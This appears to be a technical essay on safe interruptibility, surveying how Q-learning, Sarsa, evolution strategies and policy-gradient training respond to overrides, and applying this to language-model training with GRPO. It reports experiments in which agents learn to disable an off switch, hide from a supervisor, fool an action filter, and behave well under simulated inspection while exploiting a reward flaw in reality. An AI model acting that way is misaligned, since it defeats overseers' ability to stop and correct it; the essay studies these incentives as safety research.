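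The other three objectives use a table of values Q(s, a) that satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[value of the next state s′],

and differ in how they value s′. *Bellman optimality*, the objective of Q-learning, uses the highest Q(s′, a′) on offer. *Virtual policy value* draws a′ from the agent's own policy π, even if the agent will end up doing something else. *Empirical policy value* draws a′ from P_A, so it uses the action that the agent really takes next. Langlois and Everitt accordingly split Sarsa into Virtual Sarsa, which has the same update as Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa, which is the ordinary kind.

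The Bellman optimality equations do not contain P_A, so they are the same as for the unmodified task and have the same solution. The same is true for virtual policy value once the policy always takes the highest-value action. This extends the Q-learning theorem from interruptions to modifications of any kind, including those that depend on the policy. The agent must still carry out every action in every state infinitely often, which no exploration scheme can guarantee in general because P_A might block some actions altogether.

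The empirical equations may have no solution. In Langlois and Everitt's example, the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent has three actions. Action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same choice. The rule replaces action 3 with action 2 exactly when the policy picks action 3 with certainty. If the policy sometimes takes action 1, action 3 is worth more than 2, so the agent should always take action 3. But then action 2 replaces it, and action 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so no policy is the best response to its own values.

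### Two ways to respond

An agent that loses reward when its actions are modified can steer towards states where this happens less often, for example by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt say that a learning algorithm that favours such policies has an *adversarial state incentive*. The agent can also stay in the same states and change its policy to avoid modification. It might choose movements that a filter will let through, or its network might come to look harmless to an inspector. An algorithm that favours these changes has what they call an *adversarial policy incentive*. They cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool the trained filter that screened its actions.

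| Objective | Typical algorithm | Steers towards states with fewer overrides? | Changes its policy to escape an override on the spot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | evolution strategies | yes | yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | no | no |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | no | no |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |

Empirical Sarsa is a halfway case because its table entry Q(s, a) is the return that follows when the agent carries out a now and faces modifications later. An agent that picks the action with the highest entry therefore accounts for later modifications but assumes that its present choice will be carried out.

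Langlois and Everitt derive the incentives partly from influence diagrams, graphs of what affects what in a decision problem. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) later showed that one such diagram can have two reasonable readings that give opposite answers about an agent's incentives. It lists the modified-action analysis among the applications that this puts in doubt. The "no" entries for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa don't rely on the diagrams, because a solution that doesn't depend on P_A cannot respond to it. Experiments also support the entries for the other two algorithms.

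### Passing the inspection

The main experiment models a situation in which a supervisor tests an agent in simulation before trusting it with a real task. The agent first chooses between a simulated and a real version of the task, and one time in ten it gets the version it didn't choose. In either version, it can complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in the real version, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in the real version. The agent can also abort at any point, for a reward of −3.

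When the agent enters the real task, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort. The agent's permitted actions in one state therefore depend on what its policy would do in another.

Langlois and Everitt trained each of four algorithms 100 times, for 10 million steps per run, and each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The last column below is calculated from the rewards and the one-in-ten chance of a slip, ignoring exploration.

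| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

The supervisor wants the policy of choosing reality and completing the task, which would earn 1.8. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa started with that policy because of how the program broke ties, but all three then switched to one that earned less.

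When the supervisor forces an abort, Q-learning lowers its value for "abort", since that is the action the agent carried out. Its value for "exploit in reality" changes only on the rare occasions when the supervisor doesn't stop the agent, and it stays at 3. The agent therefore keeps choosing to exploit in reality, and the supervisor keeps stopping it. Empirical Sarsa values the real task by what usually happens there, which is an abort, so it retreats to the simulation, where nobody checks. It still doesn't learn that behaving well in the simulation would let it through.

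The evolution strategy does learn this, though it needs orders of magnitude more data. It behaves well in the simulation, where doing so lowers its reward by 1 point, and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt describe the result as a kind of "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that cooperates until it can safely stop. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four despite their low reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

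### The off switch and the whisky

The other experiments use two tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. One is the corridor with the button that disables interruptions. In the other, an agent has to reach a gold coin worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. A flask of whisky lies on the direct path. Drinking it earns 5 points, but afterwards the agent's actions are random 90 per cent of the time. It then takes much longer to reach the gold, so the agent is better off walking around the flask.

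Langlois and Everitt shrank the whisky grid to four cells by two. Random steps do little harm on a grid that small, so they biased the steps away from the gold. They also altered the corridor so that interruptions depended only on the agent's current position.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
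| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

Every algorithm that leaves the off switch alone also drinks the whisky. In both tasks, something replaces the agent's chosen action and lowers its reward. People want the agent to disregard the replacement when a supervisor causes it and to avoid it when whisky causes it. Neither the rewards nor P_A distinguishes the two cases, so an algorithm that ignores modifications will also ignore damage to itself.

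The evidence for this table is a little untidy. The paper gives the length of training as both 10 million and 100 million steps, and the number of runs as both 10 and 15. In single runs in the corridor, Virtual Sarsa wavered between pressing the button and leaving it, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to keeping the learning rate fixed to save time. The split itself matches the equations' predictions.

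### Does "on-policy" explain it?

*AI Safety Gridworlds* offered a simpler account of the same pattern. An off-policy algorithm's value estimates assume that the agent will still walk straight to the gold after drinking the whisky, while an on-policy algorithm's estimates account for the stumbling. The paper supported this by comparing two Rainbow agents: the ordinary one drank the whisky, while one that used Sarsa's update instead of Q-learning's avoided it.

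However, Langlois and Everitt point out that Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, which are all on-policy, learn three different policies in the simulated-oversight task. Virtual Sarsa learns the same policy there as Q-learning, which is off-policy.

Virtual Sarsa is arguably not on-policy, because it learns the value of the agent's own policy, which isn't the behaviour the agent follows when overrides are in force. Classifying it as off-policy would rescue the older account's prediction for the whisky and the off switch. The prediction would still fail for Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy, which are on-policy by any definition, since one hides from the supervisor and the other deceives him.

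The quantity that the algorithm credits to an action does predict the behaviour. A gridworld side experiment with Rainbow fits this explanation. When Rainbow added up three steps of actual reward before using an estimate, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because those rewards already reflected the stumbling.

### Recording the action before or after the change

An agent can get both tasks right if its designers decide, for each modification, which action the algorithm records. When a drunk agent just to the left of the gold in the small grid chooses to go right, that choice is executed 10 per cent of the time. The other 90 per cent of the time, the agent takes a random step, which goes right with probability 0.1. It therefore moves right with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

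If Q-learning records the executed action, a stumble to the left updates the entry for "left". The entry for "right" then includes only the steps that went right, all of which reached the gold, so being drunk seems harmless. If Q-learning records the chosen action instead, every stumble is recorded under "right". The agent learns that choosing "right" in this state works about one time in five, and it learns to avoid the whisky.

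A modification becomes part of the environment, like ice on the floor, when designers record the action the agent chose. If they record the executed action instead, the modification counts as a change to the agent's choice, which Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa disregard. The gridworld researchers found that Rainbow ignored interruptions from the off switch only once they made it record the executed action. Langlois and Everitt propose recording the executed action for an off switch and the chosen action for whisky.

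This requires designers to know in advance which modifications the agent should take into account. It also works only if the modification depends on nothing about the policy except its choice in the current state. The supervisor in the oversight experiment reacts to what the policy would do in a different state, which a description of how the world responds to a single action can't capture.

### Policy gradients with forced steps

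Neither Orseau and Armstrong's theorems nor Langlois and Everitt's cover policy gradients, the usual choice for the reinforcement-learning stage of language-model training. Langlois and Everitt did, however, test REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, on a bandit with three arms whose rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The rule in this task favours the arms that the policy makes least likely, so an agent does best by preferring the worst arm. The evolution strategy learned to do this and received an average reward of 0.55. Q-learning consistently chose the best arm and received −0.46. REINFORCE chose the two better arms about equally often and received −0.54, the lowest reward of all. Langlois and Everitt left an explanation to future work.

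For ordinary interruptions, the behaviour of policy gradients follows from the derivation of the plain version. Let θ stand for the network's parameters again, and let c(h) be the probability that somebody overrides the agent after history h. Assume that neither c(h) nor the interruption policy π_INT depends on θ once the history is given. An episode's probability is then a product of these factors:

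- (1 − c(hₜ)) π(aₜ | hₜ) for each free step, where the agent acts for itself,
- c(hₜ) π_INT(aₜ | hₜ) for each forced step,
- the probability of the environment's response to each action.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the terms log π(aₜ | hₜ) from the free steps contain θ, so everything else vanishes from the gradient:

∇J = E[R Σ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ)], summing over free steps only.

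R is the reward for the whole episode, and the average is taken over episodes that include the interruptions. The trainer leaves the forced steps out of the update, which is called *masking*, and counts everything else as usual. This gives the exact gradient of J, the expected reward *with interruptions included*. A policy gradient with masking therefore has the same objective, reward maximisation, as the evolution strategy that pressed the button.

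The forced steps drop out just as the environment's responses do. Engineers already apply the same rule to text that a tool inserts into a model's answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, tells developers to compute the loss only over tokens that the policy produced. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, masks the inserted text out of the importance ratio and the loss but keeps it in the context, where later tokens can depend on it. *Selective Rollout* (2026) warns that without a mask, unexpected text from the environment makes the gradient spike.

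A learner can still learn to avoid interruptions when the forced steps are masked, because its earlier steps receive credit or blame for everything that followed. Suppose the warehouse robot goes outside half the time and sorts boxes, for a reward of 0.6, the other half. If half its trips outside earn 1 and a forced halt reduces the rest to 0, its average reward is 0.55. Measured against that baseline, the choice to go outside gets +0.45 after an uninterrupted trip and −0.55 after a halted one, or −0.05 on average, while the choice to sort gets +0.05. Training therefore makes the robot more likely to stay inside, even though the halt itself never enters the update. Without interruptions, the average reward would have been 0.8, and going outside would have gotten +0.2 each time.

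### When the override depends on the model

The derivation assumes that overrides don't depend on θ once the history is given. Many safety filters violate this assumption because they react to the chosen action. For example, if a filter slows a robot down whenever the policy chooses full speed, it intervenes more often when the policy gives full speed a higher probability, and that probability depends on θ.

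Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, solve this case for filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The gradient is correct if the update uses the log-probability of the sampled action and the value of the executed action. The filter itself must also not depend on θ. The robot's choice of "full speed" then gets the credit or blame for what happened at the lower speed. Masking would be wrong here because it would remove the choice that triggered the filter. If an interruption doesn't depend on the chosen action, the trainer may either mask the forced step or score the discarded choice. Scoring it adds only noise, because that choice had no influence on the reward.

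Overrides that depend on the policy in other ways are harder to handle. In the simulated-oversight task, the chance of a forced abort in reality equals the policy's probability of exploiting the flaw in simulation. The exact gradient includes a term for this dependence, which masking omits. A learner trained with masking would get 1 point for each exploit in simulation and would never connect those exploits with the aborts in reality. The aborts would still count against its initial choice of reality. It should therefore end up behaving roughly as Empirical Sarsa did, staying in the simulation without learning to deceive the supervisor, though Langlois and Everitt didn't test this.

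*Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that a missing term of this kind can matter in text generation. The models it covers start from a row of blanks and often fill the highest-confidence positions first. Confidence depends on θ, so θ affects the order as well as the words. The proof constructs a task with two blanks in which changing θ in some direction would raise the reward, but a gradient computed from the words alone is exactly zero in that direction.

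### What a value estimate passes back

Methods such as PPO and A2C add a critic. If the critic trains on observed returns, it learns the value of each state with interruptions included. For the robot, the value of being outside before any rain becomes 0.5, and the value of the starting point is 0.55. If the trainer bootstraps from the critic, the step out of the door gets an advantage of 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05 on every trip, so the robot learns to stay indoors even from dry trips, when nobody stopped it.

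Kenton and colleagues describe this division of labour in a one-step example. The critic is trained only to predict the reward, so a diagram that treats it as the sole agent shows no attempt to influence the world. But the critic updates its predictions from the outcomes, and the actor uses those predictions to choose actions, so together they do influence the world. This fits the result in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that A2C learned to press the button. A critic could be indifferent to interruptions if its training target used the agent's own next choice instead of the forced one, as in Virtual Sarsa. This requires a value for each action, but the critics in PPO and A2C estimate only one for each state.

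Designers also cannot change how these methods behave by choosing how to record an override. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares treating a safety filter as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. It proves that for stochastic policies and a critic that estimates the value of states, as in A2C, both descriptions give identical updates at every step of training. The proof assumes that the update scores the action the policy sampled, as Gros and colleagues recommend. With Q-learning, however, how the override is recorded determines whether an agent drinks the whisky.

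Engineers who work on safety filters often want the agent to avoid being overridden. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared several kinds of filter on simulated balancing tasks and found that training went better when they subtracted a penalty each time the filter intervened. Markgraf and colleagues explain that without a penalty, many different unsafe choices lead to the same safe action and the same reward, so the agent can't tell which of them were nearly right. The penalty steers the policy away from choices that trigger the filter, which helps if the filter reacts to real danger, as with the whisky. But if a person overrides the agent with a stop button, the penalty gives the agent another reason to keep that person from pressing it.

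## A single checked answer: which framing the theorems need

A robot acts one step at a time, so it is clear which action an override replaces. When a language model answers a maths problem, the answer to that question depends on what counts as an action. Suppose a program can force a token, such as the end-of-answer token, on the model while it writes. In the token-level framing, each token is a choice, and the program replaces one of them. In the bandit framing, the whole answer is a single choice, so there is no separate choice part-way through for the program to replace.

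### The ingredients of the theorems

Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility needs steps, a history, a rule for when interruptions may start, and a substitute policy. Their results on Q-learning and Sarsa also need a discount, a way to get from any state to any other, and endless visits to every state and action. For one maths answer, these become:

| Ingredient | Bandit framing | Token-level framing |
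|---|---|---|
| Step | a whole answer | a token |
| History | earlier rounds and the current prompt | the same, plus the text of the answer so far |
| Start rule, I | can depend on the prompt | can depend on the prompt and on anything written so far |
| Substitute policy, π_INT | supplies a whole answer | supplies the next token |
| Discount | has nothing to act on within an answer | 1 in practice, below 1 in the theorems |
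| Reachability | the next prompt comes whatever the answer was | text only gets longer, so most prefixes need a new answer |
| Endless visits | every possible answer to every prompt | every token after every possible prefix |

The bandit framing can describe some overrides, such as an operator replacing the model's answer to certain prompts with a stock refusal. But as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, this framing has no state space or transitions, so it can't describe a stop after the fiftieth token. It also can't describe a model that acts to avoid being stopped, because that requires an early choice that affects whether a later one goes ahead.

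A framing with several turns can describe both, as long as the stop comes between turns.

Orseau and Armstrong's proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the start rule and the substitute policy depend only on the current state. Text fits this assumption better than a robot does, because a text prefix records everything the model has written, while a robot's position doesn't record how it got there. Any rule that depends only on the text therefore qualifies, such as one that stops the model after 1,000 tokens. A rule that stops it after 60 seconds doesn't qualify, because the text doesn't record elapsed time.

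### One decision leaves no next action

Q-learning and Sarsa differ only in how they value the next action. If the episode ends with the answer, there is no next action, and both updates become

Q(x, y) ← (1 − α) Q(x, y) + α R(x, y).

Like the other two algorithms, Safe Sarsa, the repaired version of Sarsa, estimates the average reward of each answer to each prompt. If an operator sometimes substitutes another answer and the learner records the one the operator used, the substitutions affect how often each estimate changes but not the value it approaches. Sarsa is therefore safely interruptible in this setting, although it is the standard example of an algorithm that isn't.

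Sarsa and Q-learning still choose the same answers if we join the prompts into one long discounted task, with the next prompt x′ as the next state. The values they learn now differ, because Sarsa's target includes γQ(x′, y′), where y′ may be a substitute, while Q-learning's replaces Q(x′, y′) with the highest value available for x′. But the trainer draws the next prompt without regard to the last answer, so on average the extra term is the same for every answer to x and doesn't change their order.

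### A short answer or a long one

The warehouse robot's numbers also work for an example with text. Suppose a model can answer a problem in two ways. It can write a short answer from memory, which is right with probability 0.6. Or it can begin with "Let" and work through the problem, which always gives the right result if the model finishes. But half the time, a program forces the end-of-answer token immediately after "Let", so the text contains no result and earns 0.

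In Orseau and Armstrong's notation, I is ½ after "Let" and 0 everywhere else, and π_INT always ends the answer. Here θ can be 1 from the start, because half of the long answers are not interrupted and the learner can learn their value from those.

**Token-level Q-learning.** After "Let", continuing is worth 1 and ending is worth 0. Q-learning values "Let" by the better of the two, so its estimate approaches 1. The short answer's estimate approaches 0.6, and the learner prefers the long answer. (Token-level Sarsa averages over what actually happens next, values "Let" at 0.5 and prefers the short one.)

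**Policy gradient.** If p is the probability that the model begins with "Let", its expected reward is

J = 0.5p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.1p,

which falls as p rises. Training therefore moves the model towards the short answer. Masking the forced token doesn't help, since the blame falls on "Let", which the model chose freely.

The long answer earns a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so a bandit learner that records the intended answer estimates the long answer's value at 0.5 and prefers the short one.

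A bandit learner that records the executed text has three relevant arms. "Let" followed by the end token is worth 0, the short answer is worth 0.6, and the complete long answer is worth 1, so the learner ranks the complete long answer highest.

| Learner | Value of the long answer | Value of the short answer | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level Q-learning | 1 | 0.6 | long |
| Token-level Sarsa | 0.5 | 0.6 | short |
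| Policy gradient, in either framing | 0.5 | 0.6 | short |
| Bandit, intended answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | short |
| Bandit, executed text | 1 | 0.6 | long |

The "intended answer" is an awkward idea here because, when the program ends the text after "Let", the model hasn't yet written the rest of the long answer. The trainer can only credit the intended answer by treating all answers that begin with "Let" as a single arm. Grouping answers this way may be less artificial than it sounds. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which defends the bandit view for verifiable rewards, argues that a model's many different answers to a prompt typically fall into a few "reasoning modes", such as a familiar solution path, and treats each mode as an arm.

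The learner that records executed text reaches the same preference as token-level Q-learning, but its table doesn't show that a stop occurred. It has learned only that a one-word answer has zero value. Langlois and Everitt described the same recording choice in their off-switch and whisky examples.

In the bandit framing, the forced ending isn't an interruption in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. Their start rule takes effect before the agent acts, so it would have to replace short answers as often as long ones. This program replaces only answers that begin with "Let", so the override depends on the chosen action. Langlois and Everitt's broader model, the modified-action Markov decision process, covers that case, and so does their theorem about Q-learning. At the token level, "Let" is already part of the history when the program intervenes, so the forced ending meets Orseau and Armstrong's narrower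 definition.

A trainer could also remove the effect of the stops from the policy gradient by reweighting the answers, as engineers do for stale data. Complete long answers appear half as often as they would under the model's own policy, so each gets a weight of 2, while the cut-off texts get a weight near 0. The long answer then counts as ½ × 2 × 1 = 1. This works only if the weight applies to the whole answer. The token-by-token ratios in PPO and standard GRPO would give "Let" a ratio of 1, because the stops did not affect that choice, so its blame would stay the same. The correction also becomes useless as stops approach certainty, because the weights grow without limit.

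### Text that only grows

Some of the theorems' conditions are easy to meet. A fixed vocabulary and a maximum length make the number of prefixes finite, and a reward of 0 or 1 is bounded.

Orseau and Armstrong's reachability condition requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time, which is impossible within one answer. A model that has written that 17 × 4 is 78 can add that this was a mistake, but it can't return to the state before the mistake. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) assumes this structure by sorting the states into layers, one for each step, with no state in more than one layer. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) simplifies its mathematics by treating a finished text as an absorbing state, one that the process never leaves, so no other state is reachable from it.

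The remedy is to follow each answer with a new prompt. If the trainer keeps drawing every prompt, the model can eventually get from any prefix to any other. Orseau and Armstrong list episodic tasks among the settings where it makes sense to ask whether an agent converges to the best value.

A maximum length can also replace the discount. In the usual convergence proof, a discount below 1 shrinks the error that each estimate picks up from the next state's estimate. With a maximum length, the proof can instead work backwards from the end of the answer. The last possible token has no next state, so its estimate is an average of observed rewards and converges. The estimates one token earlier depend only on rewards and on values that have already converged, so they converge too, and so on back to the first token.

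Endless visits to every prefix are impossible in practice. With 100,000 tokens to choose from and 1,000 steps, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prefixes for a single prompt. A run that sampled a billion answers to that prompt couldn't try every two-token opening, of which there are ten billion. The bandit framing has the same problem, since each possible answer is an arm. The short-or-long example works on paper because only two prefixes matter, the bare prompt and the prompt followed by "Let". For real text, a network has to estimate the value of unseen prefixes from the ones it was trained on. The proofs are about tables, so they don't cover these estimates.

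### One answer or the whole training run

Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility by what happens as the number of steps, t, goes to infinity. If the agent's lifetime is one answer, t stops at the maximum length and there is no limit to take. The model also doesn't learn during that lifetime, because its parameters normally stay fixed while it writes, so a stop can only change its policy through a later update.

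The definition makes more sense if the lifetime is the whole training run. The history then contains every earlier prompt, answer, stop and reward. The "agent" is the network together with the training algorithm, because earlier stops influence later tokens only through the updated parameters.

This reading also has a problem. The value in the definition adds up discounted rewards over the agent's entire future, so the reward for the next answer would count towards the tokens of this one. Language-model trainers end each return where the answer ends, so a token is credited only with reward from its own answer, even though the history that shapes the policy spans the whole run.

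A natural adaptation is to count answers instead of steps. Let J₀(π) be the expected reward of policy π on a fresh prompt with no forced tokens, let πₙ be the model after n training answers, and let π* be the best policy without interruptions. Training is then safely interruptible if, for every start rule and substitute policy, some sequence θₙ tending to 1 gives

J₀(π*) − J₀(πₙ) → 0 with probability 1.

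In the example, J₀ = p + 0.6(1 − p), and the best policy always writes the long answer and earns 1. Token-level Q-learning reaches this policy. A policy gradient pushes p towards 0, which leaves its policy permanently 0.4 short of the best on prompts where nobody would have stopped the model.

El Mhamdi and colleagues' condition on each update avoids the question of lifetime, since one can check it after a single answer. The policy gradient also fails this condition because, given that the model has written "Let", the size and sign of the update to "Let" depend on how often the program forces an ending.

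### The case that the tokens are a bandit in disguise

Several researchers argue that the token-level framing adds nothing for single answers. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that the decision process reduces to two states, the prompt and the finished answer, because appending a given token always has the same result. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) works through the token-level gradient and ends up with the bandit problem again.

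Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, take the argument furthest. They object to the usual token-level model's assumptions that a state is just the list of actions so far and that every token receives an equal share of the credit for the final reward. Together, they argue, these assumptions make the decision process "degenerate", meaning that writing tokens is just a way of assembling one arm of a bandit. They then try to show that GRPO amounts to *supervised fine-tuning* (training that raises the probability of example texts) on the model's own checked answers.

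Their derivation starts from the GRPO objective and simplifies it:

1. They drop the penalty for drifting from a reference model, citing evidence that it has little effect.
2. They assume that no token's probability ratio has reached the clipping limit.
3. The advantage, meaning the reward less the baseline and scaled, is the same for every token in an answer, so they move it outside the sum over tokens.
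4. With rewards of 1 and 0, all the correct answers to a prompt share one advantage, A⁺, and all the wrong ones share another, A⁻.

For a group of G answers, and with the division by answer length absorbed into A⁺ and A⁻, this leaves

∇J = E[(1/G)(A⁺ Σ ρₜ ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) + A⁻ Σ ρₜ ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ))],

where the first sum runs over the tokens of correct answers, the second over those of wrong answers, and ρₜ is the probability ratio. Training imitates the model's correct answers and moves it away from its wrong ones.

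Samineni and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with supervised training on the model's own answers. One version of the supervised training gave correct and wrong answers equal weight, and another used only the correct answers. The scores are percentages of test problems solved.

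| Model and task | GRPO | Supervised, correct and wrong | Supervised, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |

On a 7-billion-parameter maths model, the supervised method scored 83.7 on GSM8K, GRPO scored 82.4, and PPO, which uses a critic, scored 81.9. Training on wrong answers alone did well on GSM8K but scored 0 on Countdown.

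Supervised training and GRPO score similarly on GSM8K but differ more elsewhere. GRPO leads by 5.5 points on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500, a harder test that the models hadn't trained for, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 49.4 after supervised training and 34.0 after GRPO, below its score before any training. Samineni and colleagues call the supervised result "slightly higher". The tables give one score for each combination, so gaps of a point or two are hard to interpret.

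The similar results are unsurprising, because the supervised method keeps GRPO's fresh samples, probability ratios and clipping, and it skips prompts where all the answers are right or all are wrong. The two methods differ mainly in how they weight correct and wrong answers.

The derivation also proves less about tokens than it seems to, because none of its four steps uses the assumption that states consist of past actions. It relies only on giving every action in an episode equal credit. The same formula would hold for a robot that gets one reward at the end of each episode and is trained with the same advantages, since the environment's responses drop out of the gradient. The result describes the update, and it would also hold for an agent that everyone agrees is making a series of choices.

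The assumption about states does matter for whether the *problem* is a bandit. It holds only if the model has written every token itself. Once a program forces a token, the text no longer records what the model chose. If the forced token ends the answer, one can still treat the long answer as an arm worth 0.5. That is correct for maximising reward, but the description no longer distinguishes an ending the model chose from one forced on it. If the model has to continue after a forced token, its best continuation may depend on that token, so it can't settle on the best answer in advance.

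So the token-level framing can represent an interruption that the bandit framing can't. But GRPO makes the same update under either framing, so training still makes the model more likely to give the short answer.

### What a stop does to equal credit

Samineni and colleagues argue that answers often get longer during training because standard GRPO divides by length, which gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers first got shorter, then much longer, both under GRPO and under supervised training that included wrong answers. When supervised training used only correct answers, the lengths hardly changed.

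A forced ending reverses this bias, because the failed attempt at a long answer is now the shortest text. Suppose the cut-off text has 2 tokens, including the forced one, the short answer has 5 and the complete long answer has 100. If the model begins the long and short answers equally often, the average reward is 0.55. "Let" then gets +0.45/100 when the model completes the long answer and −0.55/2 when the program stops it, an average of about −0.135. The first token of the short answer gets +0.01 on average. Without dividing by length, "Let" would average −0.05 and the first token of the short answer +0.05.

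Dividing by length can even make training favour the answer with the lower average reward. If the short answer were right only 30 per cent of the time, its average reward would be 0.3, while the long answer's would be 0.5 despite the stops. "Let" would still get about −0.097 and the short answer's first token −0.02, so training would still favour the short answer. A trainer who wants stops to influence the model less should therefore first drop the division by length, although the original preference for the short answer would remain.

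### Gains from looking inside the answer

Against the view that tokens don't matter, other researchers report that token-level methods work better. Rafailov and colleagues studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. Its inventors derived it as a bandit method. Rafailov and colleagues derived it again at the token level, where the trained model assigns each token an implicit reward,

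β log [π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)],

with π_ref the model before DPO and β a constant. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary and the seniority of the post. The implicit rewards singled out the two false details, although the model had trained only on comparisons of whole answers. They describe this evidence as qualitative. They also found that keeping the five most promising partial texts during generation, instead of one, raised the rate at which a judge preferred the model's summaries by 10 to 15 per cent. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse.

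Language models don't inherit Q-learning's indifference to interruptions, even though the subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper calls a language model "secretly a Q-function". The Q-learning theorem is about an update rule, and these models needn't have trained with it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model's raw scores for the next token are the best possible Q-values for *some* token-level reward, in a version of the problem that also rewards randomness. This holds whether or not the model has learned to avoid "Let". If it has, the matching reward is one that favours short answers.

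Zhong and colleagues built a training method, Reinforced Token Optimization, on the same idea. It uses a DPO model to score every token, then runs PPO on those scores. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. It matched PPO with an eighth of the data.

They also argue theoretically that, with A possible tokens and answers of length H, a learner that sees only whole-answer rewards may have to try all A^H answers to find the best one. With a reward for each token, it needs at most A^min(ξ+1, H) tries, where ξ is small if a strong reference model gives some answer a high probability. In their example, with two tokens and three steps, that means 4 tries instead of 8. The saving comes from the extra information in the token rewards. A program that checks only the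 final result of a maths answer doesn't provide that information, whether the action is defined as a token or as the whole answer.

Without token rewards, a trainer can still credit each token by estimating the value of each prefix, as a critic does. *OPPO* (2026), one such method, starts from an ideal in which the credits add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt. Uniform credit spreads the noise of the final reward over every token. If the model chose equally often between the two answers in the short-or-long example, credit based on prefix values would assign −0.5 of the loss to a forced ending, but "Let" would still get −0.05 every time, like the robot's step out of the door.

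### States that come round again

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, agree with Samineni and colleagues that treating the whole history as the state is a weakness, but they propose to replace the state rather than abandon the decision process. In chess, a player needs only the current position to choose a move (apart from a few rules that depend on earlier moves), and many different games lead to the same position. A model that is given only the list of past moves has to learn when two lists lead to the same position.

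They use a combination lock to illustrate the drawback. An agent has to make ten correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. They trained two small networks with a form of Q-learning. The network given the agent's current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while the one given the list of past actions still hadn't reached the goal after 800,000.

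They then used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter language model on three kinds of puzzle. Given only its past moves, the model solved about 2 per cent of Sokoban puzzles and almost no Futoshiki puzzles. Given the current board instead, it solved 76 per cent of Sokoban and 75 per cent of Futoshiki. On Sudoku the gap was small, 97 per cent against about 93. A model that saw all the past boards and moves as well as the current board solved 57 per cent of Sokoban and 44 per cent of Futoshiki, so most of the gain came from seeing the board, and adding the history lowered the scores.

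Yuan and Xie made the models output each move without any reasoning, because a model that is free to reason often works out the next board in its own text. The results are therefore weak evidence about a model that writes out a long solution to a maths problem. For mathematics, Yuan and Xie suggest using what the solution has established so far as the state, but they leave testing this to others.

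Their theory explains the advantage in the same terms as the theorems on interruption. With action histories, the data needed can grow as A^H, because the learner has to cover every history that the best policy might produce. With compact states, the learner has to cover only the states, but any mistakes by the program or model that tracks the state add error.

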